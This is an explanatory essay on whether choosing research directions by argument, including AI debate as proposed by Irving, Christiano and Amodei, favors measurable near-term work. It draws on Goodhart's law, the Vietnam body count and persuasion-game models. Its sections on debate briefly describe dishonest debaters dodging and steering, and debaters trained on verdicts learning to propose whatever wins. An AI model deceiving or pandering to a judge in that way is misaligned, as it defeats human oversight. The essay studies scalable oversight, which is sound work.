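# Bias toward measurable, short-term research when directions are judged by argument

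## How research directions are judged by argument

A research direction is a line of work, larger than a single experiment, that could occupy people and require funding for years. Examples include the search for a malaria vaccine and the effort to understand how neural networks work internally. Someone has to decide which directions get staff and money, usually long before the results are in. The common method is argument-based evaluation, which means hearing the cases for and against the options and choosing between them on that basis. Grant panels and companies work this way, and AI systems have started to do so too. Google's Co-Scientist, for example, ranks scientific hypotheses by debate.

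Critics suspect that judging research directions by argument favors work with clear near-term metrics over speculative or conceptual work, much as metric-based science funding does. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what kind of decision choosing a research direction is.

### Choosing a direction and answering a question

Suppose two teams apply to a foundation that can fund only one of them for five years. Both want to make language models more truthful. The benchmark team plans to reduce the rate of false answers on a public test and expects a first improvement within six months. The theory team wants a mathematical account of what it would mean for a neural network to believe one thing and say another, and has nothing to test yet. It puts its chance of success at one in twenty and thinks success would let anyone check any model for deception.

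Unlike the theory project, the benchmark project is legible research, meaning that an outside evaluator can readily check its aims, progress and success. The two also differ in horizon, the time until a direction produces results that show whether it was worth pursuing. The theory project's horizon could be the full five years or longer. The benchmark project's horizon looks like six months, but only if the test score is treated as the result the foundation cares about. The score is a proxy, a quantity people measure in place of the result that matters, which here is whether models tell the truth on questions outside the test.

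The theory project is a long shot, a direction with a small chance of success but a very large upside, meaning its value if it succeeds. If its chance is one in twenty and it costs the same as a benchmark project that is certain to succeed, it is the better bet only if its upside is more than twenty times as large. Nobody at the foundation can measure the upside, and the one-in-twenty figure is a guess by the applicants, who want the money. The reviewers might also mark the theory proposal down simply because it departs from established work, even if it is as good as its rival. Experimenters have looked for this effect, called a novelty penalty, in real grant panels.

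Whatever the foundation decides, it will learn little about whether it decided well. If it funds the benchmark team, the scores will probably go up, but nobody will see what the theory team would have found. If it funds the theory team and gets nothing, that doesn't show the decision was wrong, because a good bet at those odds fails nineteen times out of twenty. A funder who turns down the better direction usually can't find out, whereas an examiner who marks a physics paper badly can check the solutions.

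The problem persists across settings, although who argues and what they stand to gain differ. On a grant panel, reviewers would read the two proposals, score them and argue over the ranking, mostly without the applicants in the room. In a company budget meeting, the heads of the two teams would argue for their own projects before an executive who has to set next year's budget. In an AI debate, two models would argue for the two projects, and a person or another model would pick the winner. In all three settings, whoever decides probably understands the work less well than its advocates do and has to rely on what they can show that day.

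### The basic AI debate

AI debate is a method of supervision in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, a person or model that knows less than they do and decides the debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems on tasks too hard for a person to check directly. A person who can't spot the flaw in an answer might still recognize it once a rival system points it out.

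Every debate needs a debate protocol, the rules on who speaks, what they may claim, who must prove what, and how the judge chooses the winner. The original protocol is short:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
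5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

The training would use self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did at Go. After training, the system can answer directly, without a debate.

The paper's example is a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater sees no way of changing the judge's mind and gives up. The debaters follow a single line of dispute until it reaches a point the judge can settle, rather than listing everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali. If both play well, the result on that line is evidence about all the lines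 they left out.

The hope that a short exchange can settle hard questions has some mathematical support. In a simple model, the judge is a fast algorithm H that outputs 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". If one system supplies evidence x for a statement q, the judge can handle questions of the form "is there an x such that H(q, x) = 1?" If an opponent then replies with y, the question becomes "is there an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1?" Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

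For example, Alice states how many primes there are up to some enormous limit, and how many are in the lower half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks for primality. For numbers of up to a hundred binary digits, this takes about a hundred rounds. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since human judges are not algorithms and real systems don't play perfectly.

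"AI Safety via Debate" reports one completed experiment, which used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six pixels chosen at random, and 48.2% with four. When two debaters, one honest and one lying, each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels, the judge sided with the honest one in 88.9% of cases with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit, the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

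Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting. Later the same year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questioned whether the claim holds for statements that nobody can easily fact-check. In the digit experiment, the debaters had no way to fake the pixels. But as the original paper notes, two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin flip if nobody ever reveals the coin. The outcome of a research direction is likewise unknown for years, or forever if nobody funds it. The benchmark team's advocate can finish with a number from a pilot run, while the theory team's advocate will more likely finish with an opinion about whether a definition will prove fruitful, which the judge has no way to look up.

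The original protocol makes some allowance for this. Ordinarily a debater wins by refuting one point in the opponent's case. This puts cases built from many weak pieces of evidence at a disadvantage, and the case for a long shot tends to be of this kind. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a weak point is open to attack only if the debater overstated that confidence. They also want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. They didn't test either idea, and they warn that people often judge probabilistic arguments badly. People also tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

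*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes OpenAI's experiments with human debaters in the second half of 2019. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the conversation away from their weak spots. A debater who got to set the framework had an advantage over one who could only attack it. The group tightened the rules in response, aiming for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Testing this required questions with known right answers, so the group used a book of physics puzzles, such as whether the water level falls, stays put or rises when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. Even so, several puzzles turned out to allow a reasonable case for a different answer. A question such as which of two teams to fund would not have been suitable, because it has no known right answer to check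 the judges against.

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (November 2026) continues the theoretical work by analyzing how superintelligent debaters would behave in such a game, which the 2018 paper treated largely informally.

### The McNamara fallacy and Goodhart's law

The worry that research favors what is measurable is part of an older worry about measurement. In 1921 the British statistician George Udny Yule warned, in a passage reproduced in CAUSEweb's *Quote*, that the "lust for measurement" could lead people to measure the wrong thing or to ignore some things because they couldn't measure them. The second error is now called the McNamara fallacy, which means deciding by what is easily measured and treating what is not measured as unimportant.

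The name comes from the American pollster Daniel Yankelovich, who used it in a speech to the Sales Executives Club of New York in October 1971 and in the magazine *Sales Management* that November. Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* gives the magazine text, which describes four steps. People first measure what is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes. They then disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary number. Next they presume that the rest isn't important, which Yankelovich called "blindness", and finally they say that it doesn't exist, which he called "suicide". The foundation would be taking the second step if it ranked its two applicants by expected gain on the public test and entered a zero for the theory team.

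Robert McNamara was the US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, and the standard example of the fallacy named after him is the body count in Vietnam. Guerrilla wars offer few captured cities to judge progress by. The American command hoped to win by attrition, killing enemy soldiers faster than they could be replaced, so it counted bodies. In *The War in Numbers*, the historian Edwin Moïse writes that officers were under heavy pressure to report high counts, with promotions at stake, and that some counted dead civilians as soldiers or made numbers up. Douglas Kinnard, a former Army general, later surveyed generals who had commanded in Vietnam. Nearly two-thirds of them said the count was "often inflated", according to History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*.

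Historians have mostly rejected the popular story that the Army relied on a single false number. Daddis (2011), in *No Sure Victory*, disputes that the body count was the only measure, and Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, draws on Daddis to count more than 180 metrics at headquarters. Askonas also thinks the overall body count was within 15 or 20 percent of the truth, partly because estimates of deaths from artillery and bombing were conservative. Moïse agrees that the total may have been roughly right, but he argues that this was because the invented bodies about offset the many dead whom nobody could get near enough to count.

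Faked body counts may not have been the main problem. According to Askonas, the command badly underestimated how many losses the enemy would accept and how far the enemy could limit them by declining to fight. That error fits Yankelovich's description better than the faked reports do, because even an accurate body count would not have measured the enemy's willingness to go on.

Askonas also describes a problem with short time horizons. Officers generally held field commands for six or twelve months. Rural construction and political work took much longer to show results, but a commander could reliably raise the body count within his tour. In one operation that undid years of pacification work, a division reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, and its commander was promoted. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the metric and how much to the short tours.

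Goodhart's law concerns a different failure, though people often confuse the two. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. Steele (1999) points out in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularity can be genuine but depends on the institutions in place when the data were collected. The familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's paper on the auditing of British universities.

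Moïse reports that in 1964 American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched each month. The patrols moved to crowded waters, where they could search many boats quickly, and away from places where they were more likely to meet the enemy.

Askonas argues that the body count would have stayed useful if headquarters had been able to collect it without anyone in the field knowing. Such secrecy would solve a Goodhart problem, which requires people whose rewards depend on the number, but not the McNamara fallacy, which requires only a decision-maker who looks at nothing else. At the foundation, Goodhart's law takes effect if the benchmark team, which is paid by the point, starts tuning its models to the test, whereas the McNamara fallacy can occur before anyone has started work.

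In AI debate, a judge who gives weight only to figures commits the McNamara fallacy. The judge's verdict is also a proxy for the truth, and training optimizes debaters heavily to win it. The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is a bet that verdicts will still track the truth under that pressure.

### Four positions

Some people think that judging research directions by argument favors measurable, short-term work, because an advocate who can cite a number usually beats one who can only describe a possibility. Defenders of measurable work agree that argument favors it but think this is good, because outsiders can check such work and catch its mistakes. A third group thinks the bias runs the other way, toward bold claims, because a vivid story about a huge upside is hard to refute before there are results. Others doubt that argument has much effect, and think short contracts, annual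 budgets and promotion rules shorten research horizons however people choose directions.

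## The case that argument favors work with near-term results

It would be easy to blame lazy or timid judges for a bias toward measurable work. The better version of the case assumes judges who are mostly sensible and advocates who mostly tell the truth, and it still ends with the measurable project winning too often. It has five steps:

1. A judge knows that the speakers want to win, so she discounts whatever she can't check.
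2. A speculative plan has more unproved steps than a modest one, so a critic with only a few turns finds more to attack.
3. A judge who must justify her choice to others prefers an option with easily stated reasons and known odds.
4. Directions with quick proxies arrive with more evidence.
5. Debaters who earn their reward from verdicts learn to propose whatever wins.

### A safe project and a long shot

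Suppose direction A has a 90% chance of yielding 1 unit of value, and direction B has a 5% chance of yielding 40. On average, A is worth 0.9 units and B 2.0. Someone who knew these figures and cared only about the average would pick B.

The judge doesn't know them. She accepts the 90% for A because it has a track record, but she has watched many ambitious proposals fail, so she initially gives B a 1% chance. After the debate, Bayes' rule says she should multiply her odds for B by the ratio of two probabilities, that of hearing this case for B if B were going to succeed and that of hearing it if B were going to fail. If B's advocate would have given the same speech either way, the ratio is 1 and her odds should not change, however good the speech was.

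Suppose the best available case for B has a ratio of 2. It raises her odds from 1:99 to 2:99, a chance of just under 2%. She now values B at about 0.8 units, less than A's 0.9, so she picks A and gives up 1.1 units on average. She would pick B only if she thought its chance was above 2.25%, because 40 times 0.0225 is 0.9. Starting from 1%, that takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 2.3. Reaching the true 5% would take a factor of about 5.2.

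Small changes to the numbers reverse the choice. A judge who gives B a starting chance of 1.2% and hears the same evidence picks B. So does a judge who starts B at 1% but lowers A's chance from 90% to 75%. The example therefore depends on a judge who is harder on B than on A, and the five steps are meant to explain why she would be.

### What a skeptical judge makes of silence

Economists use persuasion games to study how an interested party tries to sway a decision-maker by choosing what to reveal. In the version in *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He may report or hide each one, but he can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. The buyer decides how much to buy, and the salesman's commission rises with the amount.

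Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the salesman discloses everything that matters, including the bad data. He can always reveal everything, so he hides something only if the buyer's estimate ends up at least as high as the full truth would have made it. Her estimate is therefore never too low. But a buyer who understands his strategy is right on average, so her estimate can never be too high either, and it must match the truth every time. He discloses because of the buyer's "extreme skepticism": she assumes that anything he withholds is as bad as it could be. A salesman whose product rates seven out of ten discloses the rating because she would otherwise treat it as a zero.

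A judge who applied this habit to the foundation's two applicants would be right about the benchmark team. That team would show its pilot score if the score were good, so if it shows none, she should suspect a bad one. If she judges the theory team the same way, she will wrongly mark it down for hiding a failure, because it has no score to show.

An opposing advocate may not bring out all the relevant information. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, tested the common belief that competition between partisans is sufficient. They found that it generally isn't when the judge is naive or ill-informed, and that a well-informed and strategically sophisticated judge may not need competition. The judge needs less knowledge and sophistication when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the underlying condition as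 the requirement that, whatever the truth is, at least one speaker wants it known.

A zero-sum debate seems to meet that condition, because any fact that hurts one debater helps the other. But these results concern information that a speaker can prove. Competition can bring out a document that one side would rather hide. B's advocate wants the judge to know that the chance is 5%, but the theory team has no document that proves it.

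People are also less suspicious than the buyer in the model. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) found that senders in laboratory disclosure games often withheld unfavorable information, and that many receivers weren't skeptical enough when information was missing. This makes the first step less accurate as a description of real judges. A judge who wasn't skeptical enough about missing information would be too lenient toward the theory team, and also toward a benchmark team that had hidden a bad pilot.

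### Long plans and short debates

B's 5% could come from a plan with five steps, each with a 55% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. A might need only two steps at 95% each, which gives about 90%. A critic could challenge any of B's five steps, but she may use up all her turns without finding a doubtful step in A.

B's advocate has the opposite problem. Suppose the judge starts by giving each of the five steps a 40% chance, which puts the whole plan at 1%. Each step has a good argument that would raise her estimate to 55%, but making it takes a full turn. With two turns, the advocate raises B to 1.9% and loses to A. With three turns, B reaches 2.7%, which makes it worth almost 1.1 units, and wins. The two-turn limit therefore leads the judge to pick the worse project, even though nobody reasons badly.

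The original debate protocol can make this worse, because a debater ordinarily loses if even one point is refuted. Some formal results bear on how much harm this does in AI debate. Critical remarks may also sway judges more than favorable ones. Experimenters have tested this on grant reviewers by showing them critical scores.

Directions with quick proxies have a further advantage when time is short, because their advocates can choose which results to present. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of a salesman's observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports his most favorable observations, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. She isn't fooled, but only because she knows how many observations there were. Milgrom mentioned but did not explore the case where she can't verify that number.

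This case is the more realistic one for research. A benchmark team that can finish a pilot in a day could run twenty and present the best three, which the theory team can't do. A judge who thinks the benchmark team ran only three will be too impressed.

Honest evidence also accumulates faster for work with near-term results. If each small result multiplied a judge's odds by 1.3, four independent results would take B past the threshold of 2.3. A direction with monthly results could have four in four months, while B might not have its first for several years.

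### Choices that someone has to justify

Most real judges have to pick the better direction and then explain their choice to a board, a boss or the applicants who lost. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky argued in *Reason-based choice* (1993) that people facing a hard choice look for reasons that would justify it to themselves and to others. A is easy to justify because it works nine times in ten, while picking B means defending a project that will probably fail. Even a judge who funded twenty independent projects like B would have a 36% chance of ending up with nothing, although she could expect 40 units in total, against 18 from twenty like A.

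And nobody will tell her that B's chance is 5%. Psychologists and economists call uncertainty about the odds themselves "ambiguity." In the standard demonstration, devised by Daniel Ellsberg, people bet on the color of a ball drawn from one of two urns. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other holds an unknown mix. People tend to choose the known urn even when they can bet on either color, so they have no reason to expect a worse chance from the unknown one.

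Curley, Yates and Abrams (1986), in *Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*, ran five experiments to test six explanations for why people avoid ambiguity. Only one of the proposed causes affected people's choices among money lotteries. People expected others to evaluate their decision, so they took the option that seemed easiest to justify, which was the least ambiguous one.

The finding has held up, but it isn't the whole explanation. Yiu (2022), in *Curley, Yates & Abram, 1986*, repeated and extended parts of the work with 804 Americans recruited online. Evaluation by others again appeared as a reason for avoiding ambiguity, but so did anticipated regret and a suspicion that the unknown odds are stacked against the chooser. A judge listening to a paid advocate for B has more reason than most people to suspect that the odds are stacked.

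However, there is a serious problem with applying any of this to long shots. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann measured attitudes to ambiguity in more than 500 people and concluded that aversion is the exception. People showed the usual dislike of unknown odds when gains were moderately likely, but they were indifferent to ambiguity or even sought it out when gains were unlikely or losses were involved. B, a 5% chance of 40 units, is an unlikely gain, so some people might be drawn to it.

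Other research examines how easily people can tell whether a quality is good. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked students what salary they would pay a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw only one candidate offered more to the one with high grades. Students who saw both offered slightly more to the experienced one.

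Hsee's explanation is that the students knew what a 4.9 meant but had no idea whether 70 programs was a lot until they saw it next to 10. In another of his experiments, the hard-to-judge quality was the distortion rating of a CD player. Preferences again depended on whether people saw one player or both, but the reversal disappeared once he told them the range of ratings on the market, which let them judge a rating on its own.

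A gain on a public test, like the grade average, is easy to judge on its own, while "a mathematical account of deception", like the 70 KY programs, is hard to judge without a comparison. This suggests that the theory team would be at a disadvantage when reviewers score each proposal by itself, and would do better in a head-to-head debate. Hsee likewise advises anyone who is stronger on the hard-to-judge quality to seek a direct comparison.

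That advice deserves only limited weight, because 70 and 10 are counts that anyone can compare, whereas the upsides of two research directions are both guesses. The choice between A and B is closer to a choice between gambles, and the evidence on gambles seems to point in the opposite direction. In *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien report that people preferred high-variance gambles when they judged each gamble separately, but shifted to low-variance gambles when they compared them side by side.

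Direct comparison also lets decoys influence the choice. Adding an option that is plainly worse than an existing one tends to make the existing one more popular. Simonson's *Choice Based on Reasons* showed that this attraction effect is stronger among people who expect others to evaluate them, and that the decoy makes the favored option seem easier to justify. The benchmark team could easily supply a decoy by proposing the same test at the same budget with a smaller expected gain. The theory team would have more trouble devising a theory project that everyone can see is slightly worse than its own.

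Still, having to give reasons can make some people less conventional. Simonson and Nowlis (2000) found that buyers with a strong need to be different made more unconventional choices when they had to explain them (*The role of explanations and need for uniqueness in consumer decision making*). A foundation that prides itself on funding what others won't may have several such people on its panel. Having to justify a choice pushes a judge toward whatever will win her audience's approval or fit how she sees herself, which is only sometimes the safe option.

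### What advocates learn to propose

A debater who wants to win has reason to defend the research direction that the judge already thinks more likely to succeed. A manager faces a similar incentive in a model by Brandenburger and Polak (1996). If he cares about this month's share price, he picks the investment that the market already thinks more likely to succeed, even when his own information favors the other one.

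*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) showed that this can happen even when adviser and judge agree about which project is better. They disagree only about whether to fund anything, because the judge could keep the money and the adviser would then get nothing. In the paper's example, the first project is worth either 1 or 7, the second either 4 or 6, and each value is equally likely. Only the adviser knows the actual values.

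Suppose keeping the money is worth 5.2 to the judge. If the adviser always named the better project, a recommendation of the first would mean it was worth 7, and she would accept. A recommendation of the second would mean it was worth 5 on average, and she would refuse. The adviser therefore sometimes recommends the worse project. When the first is worth 1 and the second is worth 4, he recommends the first about one time in three. Because he now recommends the second less often when it is worth only 4, those recommendations become more believable, and the judge accepts them a quarter of the time. She knows he is doing this. Che and colleagues found that even the best rules she could commit to in advance, short of paying him, would reduce the pandering but not end it.

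The direction of the adviser's bias is awkward for the case against argument. He panders toward the first project, a long shot with a lower average value than its rival (4 against 5) but a higher upside. If an adviser who knows how both projects will turn out prefers the long shot, it must be one that will turn out well, so his recommendation is strong evidence for it.

That reasoning assumes that the adviser knows the outcome. B's advocate doesn't know whether B will succeed and may know little more than the judge, so recommending B barely changes the judge's estimate of its chances. Choosing between research directions therefore looks closer to Brandenburger and Polak's setting, where the safe-looking choice wins. In a field where insiders can tell good long shots from bad ones, pandering could favor bold work instead.

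### Evidence that could not exist yet

The most damaging objection to the argument is that a rational judge shouldn't punish a direction for lacking evidence that nobody could have produced yet. Milgrom's buyer can assume the worst because she knows the salesman has the data. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the earnings. One answer from his work is that investors can't be sure the manager has any information. Silence might mean bad news or no news, so managers with bad news can stay silent without revealing it.

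A small calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a project's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and let q be the chance that its advocate has a result that proves the quality. Let x be the judge's estimate when the advocate shows nothing. An advocate with a result above x will show it, and one with a result below x will hide it. Silence therefore comes from advocates without results, whose projects average 50, and from those hiding results, whose projects average x/2. Setting x equal to the average over both groups gives

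x = 100 × √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

| Chance that a result exists (q) | Judge's estimate after silence (x) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 0% | 50 |

The top row represents extreme skepticism toward a team that reports no results. The benchmark team belongs near that row because it could easily have run a pilot. The theory team belongs in the bottom row, where reporting no results does not count against a team.

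But the judge has to know which row applies, and she understands the work less well than the advocates do. The opponent can argue that a promising theory would have produced something by now. If she half believes him and sets q at 50% for a project that could not have had a result yet, her estimate for it drops from 50 to 41, even though the missing result is not evidence against it.

*Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) extends Dye's approach by letting the proposer choose the project as well as what to reveal about it, and shows that this control over the evidence can lead him to take too much risk. In one example, a safe project pays 4 for certain and a risky one pays 0 or 6 with equal chance. An observer can't see which one the proposer chose, and he cares only about her estimate of the payoff. If she expects the safe project, he does better by secretly switching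 to the risky one, because he can show her a 6 and hide a 0. She learns to expect this, and he ends up with an average of 3 when he could have had 4.

Giving the evidence to a hostile critic reverses the result. Suppose the risky project pays 0 or 8, the safe one pays 3, and the critic has proof of the outcome half the time. The critic will reveal a 0 and hide an 8. If the observer expects the risky project, the proposer averages 4 by choosing it. If he secretly chooses the safe one, he averages about 4.2, because proof of a 3 hurts him less than proof of a 0. So he chooses the safe project, although the risky one is worth more. Ben-Porath and colleagues proved that, in general, choices are too risky when the proposer has better access to evidence, too cautious when the challenger does, and efficient when access is equal.

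Two copies of the same AI system would seem to have equal access to the evidence, which is a point in favor of AI debate. Long research plans may still upset this balance. One failed step can show in the first year that a plan won't work, while proof that the whole plan works arrives only at the end, so for most of the plan's duration any decisive evidence would count against it.

The objection is right that a sensible judge need not count missing results against a long shot. But B's advocate can't raise the judge's estimate much either, so the judge decides based on her starting estimate. This hurts long shots only if that estimate is low. If she gives every such project a 1% chance of success, she values each at 0.4 and rejects them all, including the good ones. If she gives each a 3% chance, she values each at 1.2 and prefers them all to A, including the hopeless ones.

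The critic's advantage also shrinks. A judge who initially puts B at 1% because it has five doubtful steps has already counted those doubts, so she shouldn't count them again when the critic points to one, though some judges will. The shortage of turns is a separate problem because it keeps the judge from hearing existing arguments for B.

Dye's reasoning does not apply to the pressure to justify a choice, which concerns what happens to the judge afterward. That step in the argument depends on the experiments, whose results conflict for small chances of large gains.

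The strongest argument in this case is that directions with more evidence have an advantage even when no one makes a mistake. Suppose a foundation can fund one of twenty directions, ten measurable and ten speculative, and that the value of each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2 units. The judge can measure the value of the first ten exactly, but knows only that the speculative ones average 1. She will fund a measurable direction whenever at least one of them is worth more than 1, which happens about 999 times in 1,000, even though the best of the twenty is speculative half the time. Her choice is right given what she knows, but a foundation that chooses this way every year will almost never fund speculative work.

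If research directions with measurable, near-term results win nearly every time, debaters trained on the judge's verdicts would quickly learn to propose them. The original debate protocol lets both debaters give the same answer, so both would do best to propose such a direction, and the judge would stop hearing the case for anything else.

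## The case for preferring work that can be checked

Even if judging research directions by argument favors measurable ones, those may still be good choices. The immunologist and Nobel laureate Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble". He thought good scientists work on the most important problems they think they can solve, because their job is to solve problems, not just grapple with them. On this view, an important problem isn't worth five years of a team's time until someone can see how to approach it.

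Medawar's advice leaves open how to tell a soluble problem from a hopeless one. Other defenders of checkable work mostly answer that people are bad at judging this in advance, so they should choose work where they will soon find out.

### Work that could turn out wrong

In September 1963 the biophysicist John Platt gave American chemists a talk about why some fields advance so much faster than others, perhaps ten times faster. His answer, in *Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964), was that the fast fields follow a routine:

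1. Write down several rival explanations.
2. Design an experiment whose possible outcomes would each rule out at least one of them.
3. Run it so that the result is clean.
4. Refine the explanations that are left, and start again.

He took molecular biology and high-energy physics as his models. In one of his examples, physicists wanted to know whether certain particle reactions conserve mirror symmetry. They thought of a test over supper, had rearranged the apparatus by midnight and had found by 4 a.m. that they do not.

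Platt wanted scientists to ask of any theory what experiment could disprove it, and of any experiment what hypothesis it could disprove. He was tempted to recommend the same test to government agencies, which he thought should fund people with rival hypotheses and crucial experiments ahead of people who want to make "a survey". Agencies using this test would judge proposals by argument, asking the same question of each.

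Either of the foundation's two applicants might do better on that question. The benchmark team can promise a higher score, but a higher score may not rule out any explanation of why models give false answers. The theory team would pass if it could name a finding that would show its definition of belief to be wrong. Platt disliked measurement for its own sake and complained that scientists measure and compute but "do not exclude". He admired how chemists worked out the structure of benzene. A certain family of derivatives should have five members if benzene's bonds alternated and three if the bonds were equivalent. Chemists found three, and the exact weights didn't matter. Platt preferred work that can clearly fail, which overlaps only partly with work that has a near-term metric.

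Platt's evidence is fairly thin. He picked his examples of fast-moving fields after they had succeeded, and they may have moved fast because their problems happened to allow decisive experiments. His example of a slow field was his own, theoretical chemistry, where two schools had disagreed about chemical bonds for 30 years without either disproving the other. Chemists now treat the two theories as different approximations to the same quantum mechanics. The approximations agree if carried far enough, so probably no experiment could have decided between them. An unsigned note at the end of an MIT copy of Platt's article adds that nobody could directly test atomic theory or Copernican astronomy when they were new.

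### Why judges need feedback

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree, because Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist, had spent much of his career showing that expert intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition served them well. Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions, and some could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests did. Long-range political forecasters don't meet both conditions, and in a study by Philip Tetlock, experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

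A person can be skilled at one task and unskilled at a closely related one. Kahneman and Klein note that finance professionals and intelligence analysts may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Their success with short-term judgments can make them overconfident about long-term ones.

Kahneman and Klein's description seems to fit a grant reviewer, though they weren't writing about research funding. She learns within a year or two whether an experiment she approved worked, but she almost never learns whether a direction she rejected would have mattered. She is probably drawing on skill when she says the benchmark project is well designed, but probably guessing when she assesses the theory project's prospects. Defenders of checkable work conclude that judges should stick to questions they have had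 a chance to learn to answer.

But if she can't tell which theories will succeed, her own feeling that this one is hopeless deserves no more trust than its advocate's enthusiasm. Some feedback is also misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true. Likewise, a funder who never supports theory will see it rarely produce anything, which will seem to confirm her doubts.

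Even accurate feedback may not change a judge's mind. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, the training school's statistics showed that his unit's assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt that he understood each candidate. The army could act on the statistics anyway. This is a reason to decide in advance what will happen if a test fails, so that nobody has to be persuaded at the time.

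### What an early test is worth

Early tests let a funder stop. Suppose the five steps of direction B, each with a 55% chance of working, take a year apiece. If nobody can tell that a step has failed until the end, the foundation pays for five years every time. If each failure shows within the year, the foundation can stop at once, and the average project lasts

1 + 0.55 + 0.55² + 0.55³ + 0.55⁴ ≈ 2.1 years.

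With yearly tests, the same money pays for about 2.4 times as many long shots, and the average return on five years of funding rises from 2.0 units to about 4.8. A long shot without yearly tests would need more than twice the upside to compete with one that had them. The safe direction A gains almost nothing from early tests because it seldom fails. The calculation therefore supports choosing long shots that can fail early, but gives no reason to prefer safe projects to long shots.

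It also assumes the tests are accurate. If each of the first four tests wrongly rejected a quarter of the steps that had worked, the return would fall to about 1.9 units, slightly less than with no tests.

Tests can also limit the power of reputation, because a newcomer with a good method doesn't have to win over established experts. Platt's example was Louis Pasteur, who took up a new biological problem every two or three years. Each time, specialists knew far more than he did, but within months he solved problems they had been unable to solve.

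### Protein folding and psychology

The statistician David Donoho argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that machine learning advanced so quickly because its researchers share data, share code and compete in public challenges. A challenge sets a task with a public dataset and a numerical score, and ranks the entries on a leaderboard. Researchers can see what works, copy it, change something and try again within hours. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded early contests like this in speech and face recognition. Donoho admits that he and other mathematical scientists at first struggled to accept that a whole field could rest on leaderboards with so little theory behind them.

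One of his examples is protein structure prediction. Roughly every two years since 1994, the organizers of a contest called CASP have given teams the chemical sequences of proteins and asked them to predict the three-dimensional shapes. The organizers then compare the predictions with shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Scores improved gradually for years and then jumped after Google's DeepMind, a newcomer to the field, entered its AlphaFold system in 2018. DeepMind didn't need to persuade a panel of protein chemists that its approach was promising. CASP gave quick feedback on each attempt, but the direction as a whole had a very long horizon, since AlphaFold arrived 24 years after the first contest.

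Psychologists, by contrast, ran many quick experiments but seldom repeated one another's. When a large group repeated 100 of them, fewer than half gave the same result, according to a lecture by Broderick (2024). Broderick also cites an attempt to confirm 53 papers on cancer and blood disease, which succeeded for only six. *Frictionless reproducibility* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, contrasts Donoho's fast-moving fields with this unreplicable research, which it blames for destroying much of social psychology.

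However, psychology complicates the case for preferring legible work. Its experiments were short, had clear aims and produced numerical results, so most of them would have looked like safe choices to a funder. Yet researchers mostly didn't check those results, although they could have.

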